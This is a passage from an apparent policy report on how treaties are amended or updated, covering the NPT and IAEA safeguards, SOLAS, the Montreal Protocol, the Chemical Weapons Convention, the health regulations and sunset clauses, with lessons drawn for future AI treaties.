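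The IMF and the World Bank are alike enough to make an unusually good comparison, but their voting rules differ. The IMF needs 85 per cent of the votes to change its members' shares, a higher bar than the World Bank's for increasing its capital. The United States holds more than 15 per cent, so it can block such a change alone. In December 2010 IMF members agreed to give emerging economies a larger share, but the change took effect only in January 2016, mostly because it needed the US Congress's approval. Some of that delay came from the voting rule and would have happened whatever the outside options were.

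Lipscy's argument suggests why the appeals court is still closed. In the 1990s the two largest markets wanted the reform, and the countries that resisted needed access to those markets. Now the United States, the world's largest importer, is blocking the repair. The other members could write a new treaty with a working court and leave the old one, as the Americans and Europeans did in 1995, but they would give up whatever limits the present rules still place on American tariffs. So far they have set up arbitration among themselves and stayed in the WTO.

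## How did nuclear safeguards get fixed while the treaties stayed the same?

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) took effect in 1970, and its parties have never amended it. But the inspections that support it have changed a great deal since 1991, when the world learned that Iraq had been working towards a bomb at a site that inspectors regularly visited. Governments made the repairs through separate documents that each state can accept or refuse.

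Under the NPT, five nuclear-weapon states (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) promise to pursue disarmament, and all other parties promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. In return, the non-nuclear states may use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes. The treaty has 191 parties, counting North Korea, which announced its withdrawal in 2003. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined.

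The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which some people want to copy for AI, checks that non-nuclear states keep their promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. Its checks, known as safeguards, include cameras, seals, visits by inspectors and audits of nuclear material. A Board of Governors of 35 states makes most of the agency's decisions, usually by majority vote.

### Who has to agree to amend the NPT?

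The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, as published by the UN disarmament office (UNODA), requires a majority of all parties, or 96 of 191, to approve an amendment. That majority must include all five nuclear-weapon states and every other party on the IAEA's Board when the amendment is circulated. All of these states must then ratify the amendment, along with enough others to make up a majority. Even then, it binds only the states that have ratified it.

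The nuclear-weapon states always sit on the Board because its ten near-permanent seats go to the countries with the most advanced nuclear technology. India is also a member but has no vote on the NPT. That leaves more than 30 Board members that can veto an NPT amendment, compared with five states under the UN Charter. If 33 states each had an independent 95 per cent chance of accepting an amendment, the chance that all would accept it would be about 18 per cent.

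Board members often disagree. In June 2026 the Board voted 21 to 3, with 10 abstentions, to tell Iran to account for its enriched uranium, according to ExchangeMonitor's *IAEA Board of Governors passes resolution ordering Iran disclosure* (2026). Russia, China and Niger voted against. While Niger holds its Board seat, it can veto changes to the NPT just as the United States can.

### What the inspectors missed in Iraq

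Iraq accepted safeguards in the early 1970s. Inspectors visited its nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, and confirmed that the uranium fuel Iraq had declared was still there. Meanwhile, Iraqi scientists were working on uranium enrichment in other buildings there and elsewhere in the country. After Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered it to open its nuclear programme to inspection. By the summer of 1991, inspectors had found several secret efforts to enrich uranium.

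The main problem was the IAEA's inspection routine, not the treaty's wording. Article III of the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires safeguards on all nuclear material "in all peaceful nuclear activities" of a state without nuclear weapons, which includes material the state has failed to declare. But the IAEA had built its routine around declared material, so inspectors could confirm that a government's accounts were correct without learning whether they were complete.

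### Old powers first, then a new agreement

The agency began with powers it already had. In 1992 the Board confirmed that inspectors could demand a special inspection of places a state had not declared. It also changed a reporting rule, Code 3.1, so that states had to give details of a new plant as soon as they decided to build it, instead of only 180 days before nuclear material arrived.

North Korea soon tested the first of these powers, the special inspection. In 1993 the IAEA demanded access to two sites it suspected of holding undeclared nuclear waste. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the NPT, though it suspended that decision a few months later. The IAEA has not demanded a special inspection against a government's wishes since then, so the power is mostly theoretical.

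Later in 1993 the agency's staff began a wider review and sorted the measures it proposed by whether they needed new legal authority. Those that did not, such as wiping surfaces for traces of enriched uranium in places inspectors could already enter, went ahead from 1995. The rest went into the Model Additional Protocol, a standard agreement that the Board approved in May 1997, six years after the discoveries in Iraq.

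A state that accepts the protocol tells the IAEA about its uranium mines, its research on making nuclear fuel and its factories for sensitive equipment. Inspectors can visit any building on a nuclear site, often at 24 hours' notice or less, and can take samples elsewhere. NTI (2021), an American nuclear security non-profit, notes that states must also give inspectors multiple-entry visas valid for at least a year. Otherwise, a government could use visas to delay an inspection without refusing it.

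This route avoided the NPT's amendment rule because the treaty leaves the details of safeguards to separate agreements between each state and the IAEA. Once the Board had approved the new protocol, each state could sign it without any other state's consent. All five nuclear-weapon states and India also have protocols, but NTI says these differ greatly from the standard one.

### How quickly did states accept it?

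These figures come from the dates in the IAEA's *Status List* (2024):

| End of year | States with a protocol in force |
|---|---|
| 2000 | 11 |
| 2005 | 59 |
| 2010 | 102 |
| 2015 | 125 |
| 2020 | 136 |
| 2024 | 143 |

The early figures are slightly too low, because the list gives later dates for states that replaced an earlier protocol when they joined or left the EU. The biggest jump came on 30 April 2004, when the EU's 15 members at the time brought their protocols into force together. The pace then slowed, with only 18 states added between 2015 and 2024. Saint Vincent and the Grenadines has since brought a protocol into force, and the EU (2026) told the Board in June that Guinea and Somalia had done the same this year, bringing the total to at least 146.

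There is some evidence that the protocol exposes nuclear work that the old system missed. In 2004, while preparing its first declaration under the protocol, South Korea admitted that its scientists had secretly enriched a tiny amount of uranium four years earlier. The government volunteered this, but it might well have kept quiet if inspectors had not been about to gain wider access.

After a state accepts the protocol, the IAEA can take years to conclude that all of the state's nuclear material is in peaceful use. For 2024, it reached that conclusion for 75 of the 137 states with both a full safeguards agreement and a protocol. For most of the others, it could conclude only that the material they had declared was in peaceful use, because the wider evaluation was unfinished.

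### Why do some states refuse?

Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Saudi Arabia, Syria and Venezuela still had no Additional Protocol in force at the end of 2024, for different reasons. Egypt objects to accepting more inspections while Israel stays outside the NPT. Brazil wants to protect its enrichment technology and its nuclear-powered submarine project. It also argues that states without nuclear weapons have already done more than their share while the nuclear powers keep theirs. Argentina and Brazil inspect each other through a joint agency, which they present as an adequate substitute.

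Saudi Arabia's crown prince said in 2018 that his country would build a bomb if Iran did, which is a plausible reason for it to want to keep that option. Syria built what the IAEA judged in 2011 was very likely a secret reactor. The agency had not found it before Israel bombed it in 2007.

Supplier countries have tried to discourage countries from refusing the protocol. In 2011 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, in which exporting countries coordinate their rules, made the protocol a condition for buying enrichment and reprocessing technology. But the group decides by consensus, and Argentina and Brazil are members, so the rule accepts a regional inspection arrangement like theirs as an alternative.

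### A smaller repair, still unfinished after 20 years

The IAEA also had to correct its own small quantities protocols, which reduce inspections for states with little or no nuclear material. The original text did not require these states to send a first report of what they held, and inspectors had no right to make their normal visits. Nobody could check that a state had as little as it claimed.

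The Board approved a stricter text in September 2005, but each state had to accept it by exchanging letters with the agency. By June 2025, 86 states had the new text and 13 still had the old one, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). Saudi Arabia, the state with the old text that worried experts most, had given it up during the previous year. The IAEA no longer draws any conclusion about the remaining states. This puts some pressure on them and doesn't require their consent.

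Staff can change their own methods more easily. They have used a revised method to produce inspection plans for 45 states that have the Additional Protocol and a clean overall finding. They estimate how long each state would need to obtain enough material for a bomb by various routes, and concentrate on those that would take two years or less. The agency stresses that this changes no state's legal rights or duties. It needs to give that assurance because Russia and others had earlier objected that the approach would let officials treat states unequally.

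Some gaps remain that neither staff nor the Board can close alone. In June 2025, 47 states with safeguards agreements had no Additional Protocol in force. Non-nuclear states may withdraw nuclear material from normal safeguards to fuel submarines, and the agency is still negotiating how to handle this with the countries that plan to build them. Any state can leave the NPT on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests.

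### How the formal amendments fared

The IAEA's Statute is much easier to amend than the NPT, at least on paper. Under the rule reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), two thirds of the members voting must approve an amendment, and two thirds of all members must then accept it. No state has a veto, and an amendment binds every member, although one that objects may leave the agency. Three amendments have taken effect, in 1963, 1973 and 1989. The first took about 16 months from approval, the second about three years and the third about five.

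A fourth, approved on 1 October 1999, would enlarge the Board from 35 to 43 seats. According to the IAEA's *Amendment to Article VI of the Statute* (2025), 68 of the 120 members then needed had accepted it by June 2025. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Amendment to article VI, paragraph A, of the Statute* adds Niger and Senegal, which makes 70 by April 2026. Of these, 41 had accepted by the end of 2004 and only 29 have done so since, including seven after the start of 2023. Even at the faster rate since 2023, the remaining 50 acceptances would take more than 20 years.

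Each new member of the agency also raises the number that makes up two thirds. If the amendment reaches that number, the Board and the General Conference must still agree, by 90 per cent majorities, on which regional group every member belongs to. This is awkward because Israel does not belong to one.

Few governments openly oppose a larger Board. China, Russia and the United States have not accepted the amendment, but none of them can block it. Most of the states that have yet to accept it have probably just not got round to it, since a larger Board matters little to any one parliament. Veto player theory explains little of this, because the amendment can fail without anyone objecting. As a side effect, the amendment would give up to eight more states a veto over amendments to the NPT, since every NPT party on the Board has one.

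The Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material originally protected mainly material in international transport. By 2001, experts advising the IAEA had concluded that it should also cover material inside countries, and the attacks of 11 September that year made the case more urgent. The parties adopted an amendment by consensus in July 2005, and it took effect in May 2016 after two thirds of them had ratified it. It binds only those that have ratified it. President Obama started a series of nuclear security summits in 2010 that kept heads of government focused on the subject, which is probably why the amendment succeeded while the proposal to enlarge the IAEA's Board did not.

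Supporters of a ban on all nuclear tests first tried to amend the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which allowed underground tests. Its parties held a conference on extending the ban to them in January 1991, but the United States and Britain, which each had a veto, opposed the change. Governments then negotiated a new agreement, the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. India blocked the text in the negotiating forum, which worked by consensus, so Australia took it to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it in September 1996 by 158 votes to 3.

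Getting around the consensus rule did not solve the problem, because the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty takes effect only when 44 named states with nuclear reactors have all ratified it. Nine of those ratifications are missing. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States signed without ratifying, India, North Korea and Pakistan never signed, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Nearly 180 other states have ratified the treaty, but it is still not in force after 30 years.

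| Change | Flaw recognised | Who had to agree | Time taken | Route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additional Protocol | 1991 | IAEA Board, then each state for itself | 6 years to the model text; at least 146 states by 2026 | Added instrument |
| Small quantities protocols | By 2005 | IAEA Board, then each state for itself | 13 states still on the old text after 20 years | Replacement, state by state |
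| Larger IAEA Board | By 1999 | Two thirds of IAEA members | Not in force after 27 years | Formal amendment, so far without effect |
| Physical protection | By 2001 | Two thirds of the parties | 15 years | Formal amendment |
| Ban on all nuclear tests | By 1991 | 44 named states | Not in force after 30 years | Added instrument |

### What did non-nuclear states get for a permanent treaty?

The NPT had an initial term of 25 years. Under Article X, a conference would then decide by majority whether to extend it indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. When the conference met in New York in April 1995, the nuclear powers and their allies wanted a permanent treaty. Indonesia and several other non-aligned countries preferred renewable 25-year periods, so that they could ask for disarmament in return for each renewal.

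The conference made the treaty permanent on 11 May, without a vote. In return, the non-nuclear states received a list of disarmament goals and a stronger review process, with preparatory meetings before each five-yearly conference. The goals included a test ban by 1996, talks on ending production of material for bombs, and continued efforts to cut arsenals. Arab states also obtained a resolution calling for a Middle East free of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

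Unlike the extension, these promises were not legally binding. Negotiators finished the test ban on time, but it never took effect. Talks on bomb material have not produced a treaty, and Israel has not joined the UN conferences on a Middle Eastern zone, held since 2019. Arsenals have shrunk by well over half since 1995, though more because of agreements between Washington and Moscow than because of NPT conferences.

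The non-nuclear states had less leverage to trade away than it might seem. By the end of the conference, more than half the parties had backed a Canadian proposal for permanent extension, enough to win a vote. The states that held out had some leverage because they could deny the nuclear powers an extension without open dissent, but they could not stop the extension itself. Their threat to let the treaty lapse was not very believable either, because a non-nuclear state gains a lot from its neighbours' promise not to build bombs.

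The non-nuclear states still lost leverage, since they can no longer make their votes for renewal depend on progress. Many of them therefore turned to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, adopted in 2017 and in force since 2021. According to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor (2026), it is the only binding global treaty that outlaws such weapons. No state that has nuclear weapons has joined it.

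### Three failed review conferences

Review conferences cannot change the treaty. At best, they agree on a final document that assesses the past five years and sets goals for the next five. Their rules allow a two-thirds vote if consensus fails, but the parties, like WTO members, have insisted on consensus. The parties have agreed on a full final document at only 4 of the 11 conferences since 1975, and they have now failed three times in a row for the first time.

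| Conference | What blocked agreement |
|---|---|
| 2015 | The United States rejected a plan for a conference on a Middle Eastern zone free of weapons of mass destruction |
| 2022 | Russia objected to references to its occupation of Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant |
| 2026 | The United States and Iran disagreed over a sentence about Iran |

The 2026 conference ended on 22 May after four weeks. Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that the last draft included a sentence that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. Anonymous diplomats told the magazine that the United States insisted on keeping it. Iran refused, and objected that the draft no longer condemned the American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites. The conference's president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, decided not to put the text forward. He called a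 third failure "disastrous for this regime".

Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, argues that review conferences should stop focusing on regional disputes, because a single dispute was enough to block agreement at each of the last three conferences. That would make agreement easier, but the Middle East resolution was part of what Arab states received for agreeing to make the treaty permanent. If the conferences dropped the subject, those states could fairly complain that the others had broken the deal.

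"Disastrous" also seems too strong, because the NPT remains in force and safeguards continue whether or not the parties agree on a document. Arms Control Today's *Out of the Ashes* (2026) more accurately describes the review process as "becoming irrelevant". The parties have lost a place to agree on problems, including those that would need a formal amendment.

### Is it a reform if the worst cases can refuse?

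The Additional Protocol was a reform, because it changed the IAEA's powers to correct a recognised flaw, and six years was fast by the standards of international law. But governments wrote it to detect secret programmes like Iraq's, and a government like Saddam Hussein's would probably have refused to sign it. Iraq brought a protocol into force in 2012, long after its secret programme had ended, and Libya signed one in 2004, a few months after giving up its own.

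A voluntary rule can still help expose the states that stay out. When most countries accept wider inspections, a refusal attracts attention, and the agency can spend less effort on states it has already cleared. But refusal is an unreliable sign of danger, since Brazil and Syria both refused and few people think they posed the same threat. A voluntary rule is most useful when governments mainly want reassurance about one another, as Japan and South Korea might, and much less useful when a single secret programme could do most of the harm.

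Another weakness is that a state can stop applying the protocol after signing it, as Iran has done twice. Iran signed in 2003 and applied the protocol voluntarily until 2006. It resumed in January 2016, under its nuclear deal with the United States and other powers, and stopped again in February 2021. Iran never ratified the protocol, so the IAEA could not treat it as binding.

But making the protocol compulsory might not have changed much. Iran's basic safeguards agreement is compulsory, and the EU maintains that Iran cannot suspend it. In June 2025 the Board found Iran in breach of that agreement, and Israel and then the United States bombed its nuclear sites. In a statement published by Iran Watch, Iran argues that the attacks made normal safeguards impossible. The agency stopped all inspections on the ground in Iran in February 2026, its director general told the Board that June (IAEA,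 2026). By June, inspectors had been unable to check Iran's highly enriched uranium for nearly a year.

The IAEA has since reported Iran to the UN Security Council, the usual next step when a state breaks its safeguards agreement. Russia and China, which voted against the Board's June resolution, can veto any action there.

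## Which treaties update their rules without a new round of ratification?

The expansion of the IAEA Board is still not in force, mostly because governments have not got round to accepting it. Treaties on shipping, the ozone layer, chemical weapons and infectious disease have a way around this problem. Governments can change the main text of each treaty, which sets out its purposes, institutions and voting rules, only by ratifying an amendment. But the details that go out of date soonest, such as equipment standards and lists of chemicals, are usually in annexes that governments can change by a quicker procedure. A government accepts that procedure when it joins the treaty, so its parliament normally doesn't have to approve every later change.

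### Ship safety: counting silence as consent

Governments adopted amendments to the 1960 International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS) six times between 1966 and 1973. None was formally accepted by the two thirds of parties needed for it to take effect, according to *Conventions*, a guide by the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping. As more states joined, amending the convention took more acceptances than bringing it into force had.

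In 1974 governments wrote a new convention that included all six failed amendments. They also added a procedure called tacit acceptance, under which an amendment takes effect on a set date unless enough states object. Article VIII, which i-law's *The Ratification of Maritime Conventions* reprints, sets out the steps. IMO circulates a proposal at least six months before its Maritime Safety Committee considers it. Two thirds of the parties present and voting can adopt it, if at least a third of all parties are present. Governments then have two years to object, or as little as one if the committee shortens the period. The amendment fails if more than a third of the parties object, or if the objectors' merchant fleets make up half the world's tonnage. Otherwise it takes effect six months later for every party that has not objected. An amendment therefore takes at least two years from proposal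 to effect.

The same number of governments can block an amendment under both rules, but the old rule counts silence as refusal and the new one counts it as acceptance. Suppose a convention has 150 parties. Under the old rule an amendment fails if 51 of them do not accept it, and under the new one it fails if 51 object. If half the governments never reply, the old rule still requires 100 acceptances, so the amendment fails even if nobody opposes it. Under the new rule it fails only if 51 of the 75 governments that reply object, which is more than two thirds of them.

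Objecting to an amendment could also cause trouble for a state's ships in foreign ports. The amendment does not bind the state, but other governments need not recognise its safety certificates on the subject. Shipowners have less reason to lobby for an objection because amendments about a ship's structure normally apply only to ships built afterwards, so owners don't lose the money they spent complying with the old rule.

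The attacks of 11 September 2001 led to one of the quickest uses of tacit acceptance. In December 2002, a conference of 108 SOLAS parties adopted new security rules for ships and ports, as MarineLink's *IMO Adopts Comprehensive Maritime Security Measures* (2002) reported. The rules took effect on 1 July 2004, according to UN News' *Strict new UN-sponsored maritime anti-terrorism measures come into force* (2004). That was less than 19 months after adoption, close to the legal minimum of 18.

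Most uses are more routine, such as the duty to report containers lost overboard and the ban on a hazardous chemical in fire-fighting foam in IMO's *Raft of shipping rules in force from 1 January 2026* (2026). IMO says amendments usually take 18 to 24 months to enter into force, but they can take longer. The four changes in the UK government's *Amendments to the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea* (2020) took between 19 and 43 months from adoption, partly because IMO now tries to bring amendments into force together every four years so that the industry can plan.

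### The ozone layer: tightening by vote

The *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) goes further, because a government cannot opt out of a change. The parties can tighten the limits on any chemical the protocol already controls by adopting an "adjustment". The secretariat circulates a proposal six months before the meeting. The parties must try for consensus, but if that fails, they can adopt the adjustment by a two-thirds vote that includes a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others. The adjustment binds every party six months after formal notice of its adoption. The parties have never needed a vote, but each government knows it could be outvoted. Adding a new chemical, however, requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it.

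At their London meeting in June 1990, the parties to the Montreal Protocol used both procedures. The original protocol required countries to halve their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the main ozone-destroying gases in refrigerators and spray cans. An adjustment changed this to a complete phase-out. It took effect eight months later, on 7 March 1991, according to the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990). An amendment from the same meeting added more chemicals and created a fund for developing countries. It took effect in August 1992, 25 months after the meeting, and only for countries that had ratified it.

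The adjustments of December 1995 also took eight months (United Nations, *Adoption of Adjustments*, 1996). In March 2007 the United States proposed phasing out hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs) ten years earlier than planned (EPA, *Montreal Protocol Amendments*). HCFCs had replaced CFCs and did less damage to the ozone layer, but still some. The parties agreed on a faster phase-out that September. Under the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XIX/6*, developing countries had to freeze their HCFC use in 2013 at the average of 2009 and 2010. The industry body EFCTC expected the change to take effect before June 2008, less than 15 months after the American proposal.

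Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), the next generation of replacements, barely affect ozone but warm the climate. They were not on the protocol's lists, so controlling them required an amendment. Island states proposed one in 2009, the parties adopted it in Kigali in October 2016, and it took effect in January 2019 for those that had ratified it. By November 2026, 176 of the 198 parties had ratified, according to allAfrica's *Kigali Amendment Ratification Nears 90%* (2026). The Dutch Treaty Database's *Amendment to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* shows that Malta ratified only in December 2025. Malta is in the EU, which already limited these gases, so the delay probably had little to do with opposition.

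The Kigali Amendment has made progress despite slow ratification. Worldwide production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026), and almost all parties have met their first targets. Manufacturers had alternatives to switch to, and the fund approved $174.5 million for the first stage of plans in 91 countries.

### Chemical weapons: a list unchanged for 22 years

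The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon. Its annex lists chemicals that governments must declare and open to inspection. An ordinary amendment to the convention fails if any party votes against it. Otherwise, it takes effect only after every state that voted for it has ratified it. Changes to the annex follow a simpler procedure that requires no ratification. The executive council of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which enforces the convention, has 90 days to make a recommendation. If it favours the change and no party objects within another 90 days, the change passes. If a party objects, the annual conference of all parties decides, by a two-thirds vote if it cannot reach consensus. Approved changes bind all parties 180 days after formal notice.

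In March 2018 a former Russian double agent, Sergei Skripal, and his daughter Yulia fell critically ill in England from a Novichok, one of a group of nerve agents that Soviet scientists developed. Western governments blamed Russian intelligence, and Russia denied involvement. On 16 October 2018 the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed listing Novichoks (Government of Canada, 2021). The council recommended the listing in January 2019, and Russia objected.

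Russia's objection sent the question to the conference, where it might have been the only state opposed. Russia had also proposed listing other chemicals, and it dropped its opposition once the other states accepted that proposal, according to the Arms Control Association's *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals*. The conference approved both proposals on 27 November 2019, and they took effect on 7 June 2020 (OPCW, 2020). The process took 600 days. It would have taken about a year without an objection, so Russia could delay the change by about eight months but could not veto it.

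The OPCW's director-general said the 2019 decision to add Novichoks to the convention's list showed "the adaptability of the convention to changing threats", according to Business Recorder's *Watchdog bans UK attack poison in historic first*. That is generous, because it was the first change to the list since 1997. Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist who had worked on the Soviet Novichok programme, revealed the programme's existence in the early 1990s and published formulas in a book in 2008. Governments had an easy way to list Novichoks but did not use it until after an attack with one. Some may have feared that listing the formulas would advertise them. The 2019 change also disrupted little lawful work, since hardly anyone makes Novichoks for a lawful purpose.

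### Health regulations: silence binds, objection frees

The International Health Regulations, which have 196 parties, cover how countries detect and report disease outbreaks. The constitution of the World Health Organization (WHO) serves as their protected main text. It lets the WHO's annual assembly adopt regulations that bind every member except those that reject them or enter a reservation by a deadline.

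After Covid-19, governments proposed hundreds of changes to the International Health Regulations. The talks nearly collapsed, but the World Health Assembly adopted a reduced set by consensus on 1 June 2024, the last day of its session. The changes created a higher level of alert called a "pandemic emergency". According to South Centre (2025), a policy institute of developing countries, governments had until 19 July 2025 to reject any or all of the amendments, which otherwise became binding on 19 September.

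The United States rejected the amendments to the health regulations on 18 July, having already announced that it would leave the WHO. Italy and Israel also refused them. The amendments still bound most of the world within 16 months of their adoption, whereas the IAEA's Additional Protocol had reached only 59 states after eight years. States can stay out of either arrangement, but the amendments bind any state that does not reject them.

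When amendments bind every state that doesn't reject them in time, shorter deadlines give parliaments less time to review them. In 2022 the World Health Assembly cut the time before future amendments to the International Health Regulations take effect from 24 months to 12, and the time for rejecting them from 18 months to 10. Iran, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Slovakia rejected that change. The Dutch government did not object to its content but needed more time for parliamentary approval. The Pandemic Agreement, a separate treaty the assembly adopted in May 2025, leaves parliaments their usual role and takes effect only after 60 states have ratified it.

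| Change | Flaw recognised | Who had to agree | From proposal to effect | Route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six SOLAS amendments, 1966–73 | 1960s and early 1970s | Two thirds of parties, by ratifying | Never took effect | Replacement by the 1974 convention |
| Ship and port security rules | 2001 | Two thirds of those voting; a third of parties could block | Under 3 years | Formal amendment by tacit acceptance |
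| Faster end to HCFCs | By 2007 | Consensus, or two thirds with majorities of both groups | Under 15 months | Adjustment binding on all |
| Limits on HFCs (Kigali) | By 2009 | Consensus, then each state by ratifying | Nearly 10 years; 22 parties still outside | Formal amendment |
| Listing of Novichoks | 1990s, urgently from 2018 | All parties, or two thirds after an objection | 20 months | Simplified change to annex |
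| Health regulations | 2020 | Consensus, then each state unless it opted out | 3 years | Formal amendment with opt-out |

Ratification is sometimes quick. Governments cared about enlarging the UN Security Council, and that amendment took about as long as a routine change to SOLAS. The WTO's amendment on access to medicines mattered less to most of them and took 11 years from adoption to enter into force. Quicker procedures probably help most with useful changes that are too dull for parliaments to make time for.

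### Is it the procedure or the subject?

These treaties may be easy to update because their procedures are good, or because few governments object to rule changes on the subjects they cover. Most SOLAS amendments are technical, and the ozone treaty's parties had substitutes for the chemicals they restricted. If the subject matter is the reason, copying the procedures into an AI treaty would achieve little.

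The six failed SOLAS amendments are the best evidence that the procedure matters. Governments that had not accepted them one by one adopted them together in a new convention in 1974, although their subject had not changed. The London meeting of 1990 also supports this, though less clearly. The same governments took three times as long to bring an amendment into force as an adjustment, but the amendment added a new chemical and a new fund, which are bigger steps than the adjustment's faster timetable.

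A dispute at the IMO shows how much a rule's subject matters, even when the procedure for adopting it is easy. In April 2025 IMO members approved, by 63 votes to 16, a draft Net-Zero Framework that would require ships to cut the emissions from their fuel or pay. The framework would go into an annex of MARPOL, the treaty on pollution from ships, which also uses tacit acceptance. When members met to adopt it that October, the United States asked them to require explicit acceptance by two thirds of the parties instead. Lloyd's List's *US tries to hobble NZF with late bid to change acceptance rules* reports that Saudi Arabia backed the request and that most governments who spoke opposed it. Brazil's delegate said that explicit acceptance "sometimes simply does not work".

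According to Shipping Telegraph's *US wants IMO to scrap Net-Zero Framework after formal submission*, the United States argued that presuming consent was "not appropriate given the magnitude of the issue". The objection has some merit, because a charge on fuel emissions that pays into an international fund looks much like a tax, and in most democracies taxes need a parliament's approval. Supporters replied that IMO had used tacit acceptance for over 50 years and that nobody had questioned it for this framework until that week.

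Members never settled the point. After the United States threatened the Net Zero Framework's supporters with visa restrictions and port fees, members voted 57 to 49 to postpone adoption for a year, according to The Waterways Journal's *IMO Delays Net Zero Framework Vote* (2025). Adoption needs two thirds of the votes, and the 49 who wanted to go on were only 46 per cent of those voting. Members met again in the week ending 4 December 2026 but did not vote on adoption. IMO's secretary-general said that forcing a decision at the expense of unity could make later work harder, according to Gao's *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty* (2026). Members instead agreed on an outline for a weaker set of rules. These are expected to take effect in 2029 at the earliest, two years later than planned, according to Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks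 yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026).

Tacit acceptance helps when governments are inattentive, but it does not overcome opposition. Every government was paying attention to the carbon charge, and opponents stopped it before adoption, when silence does not count as consent. But both sides fought hard over the acceptance rule, which suggests they expected it to decide the outcome if the framework was adopted.

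The dispute is also about what can go in an annex rather than the main text. Several delegations now argue that compulsory payments do not belong in the MARPOL annex, according to Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week* (2026). If they are right, the framework would have to go through a slower procedure. Any treaty with both a fast and a slow procedure is open to this argument when the stakes are high.

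Cost alone does not explain why the 2002 security rules and the CFC phase-out succeeded while the carbon charge failed. The security rules were expensive for ports and shipowners, and ending CFCs closed a whole line of business for large chemical companies. But hardly any government opposed tighter security after September 2001, and the chemical companies could sell substitutes. The carbon charge would hurt oil exporters, who have no comparable replacement for what they would lose.

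### Which kind do AI rules resemble?

Some AI rules look like ordinary SOLAS amendments. Governments could update test methods, the format of incident reports or a list of dangerous capabilities with little burden on anyone, and the main danger would be that nobody found the time. A rule that limited how developers train or release their most capable models would be closer to the carbon charge. The losses would fall on a few companies and the states that host them, and a developer has no obvious substitute for its best model. Compute thresholds are hard to classify because they look technical, but changing one affects which companies have legal duties. The EU still lets the Commission change its threshold quickly, through a delegated act.

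Who can block a change also depends on how a treaty weights its members. Under SOLAS, countries whose fleets make up half the world's tonnage can block an amendment, and Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands alone register more than 40 per cent. An AI treaty that copied this clause but measured computing power instead of tonnage would probably let the United States veto amendments by itself.

Speed is also a problem, because two years from proposal to effect is quick for a treaty, but developers now replace their leading models in less than one. The ozone procedure can work in about a year because governments cannot opt out, and they may be unwilling to give up that right for AI.

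IMO has already written rules for one kind of autonomous system. In May 2026 its safety committee adopted a code for cargo ships that sail by remote control or by themselves, described in DNV's *IMO MSC 111* (2026). A human master remains responsible for the ship and must be able to intervene, though not necessarily from on board. The code has been voluntary since July, and a compulsory version will follow in 2032 at the earliest. Tacit acceptance accounts for as little as 18 months of that wait. Governments and companies will use most of the rest to collect experience and find out what the compulsory rules should be.

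## Do expiry dates and interim agreements make later reform easier?

A sunset clause ends a law or power on a set date unless somebody renews it. Many treaties have end dates too, and governments in a hurry sometimes sign an interim agreement and promise to negotiate a better one later. An end date makes expiry the default, so supporters of a rule must persuade the veto players to keep it, instead of opponents having to persuade them to change it.

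### What an end date does to the bargaining

In the earlier example, three states want testing levels of 30, 50 and 80, the rule is at 40, and under unanimity they cannot agree on any change. Now suppose the treaty expires after five years, and without it there is no testing, a level of 0. The lenient state would rather have any level up to 60 than 0, and the other two would accept any level. The three can therefore agree on any level up to 60.

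The new rule could be looser or stricter than the old one, depending on who writes the proposal. The lenient state would offer 30, and the others would accept it rather than lose the treaty. The strict state would offer slightly less than 60. The three states might also renew the rule at 40, which takes the least work and which they all prefer to having no treaty. An end date therefore forces the members to decide, but they can do so without fixing the rule's flaws.

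An expiry date becomes a drawback if one member stops wanting the rule. Suppose the lenient state elects a government that wants a level of 5. It could not lower a permanent rule, because the strict state would refuse. But when a treaty is about to expire, the new government can reject any level above 10, so testing falls from 40 to 10 or less even though the other two states want the rule kept. A government that wanted no testing could end the treaty by not renewing it.

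An end date helps reform when every party with a veto would be worse off without the rule. If even one of them would be content to let it lapse, an end date puts the rule at risk.

### A programme that almost everyone wanted to keep

In 2007 the US Department of Homeland Security began regulating security at plants that hold dangerous chemicals. About 3,300 high-risk sites had to control access, report incidents and check their staff against the government's terrorist watchlist. Congress authorised the programme only for limited periods. In July 2023 the House voted 409 to 1 to extend it for two years, as the Congressional Research Service's *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security* (2023) records. Senator Rand Paul objected when the bill reached the Senate, the senators left for their summer break without passing it, and the programme ended on 28 July.

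Paul complained that the programme burdened businesses and duplicated other rules. Auditors had indeed found in 2021 that six other federal programmes had some overlapping requirements, and that the law's exemptions left possible gaps. Congress could have removed the overlaps and closed the gaps, but the lapse ended the useful parts along with the duplicates.

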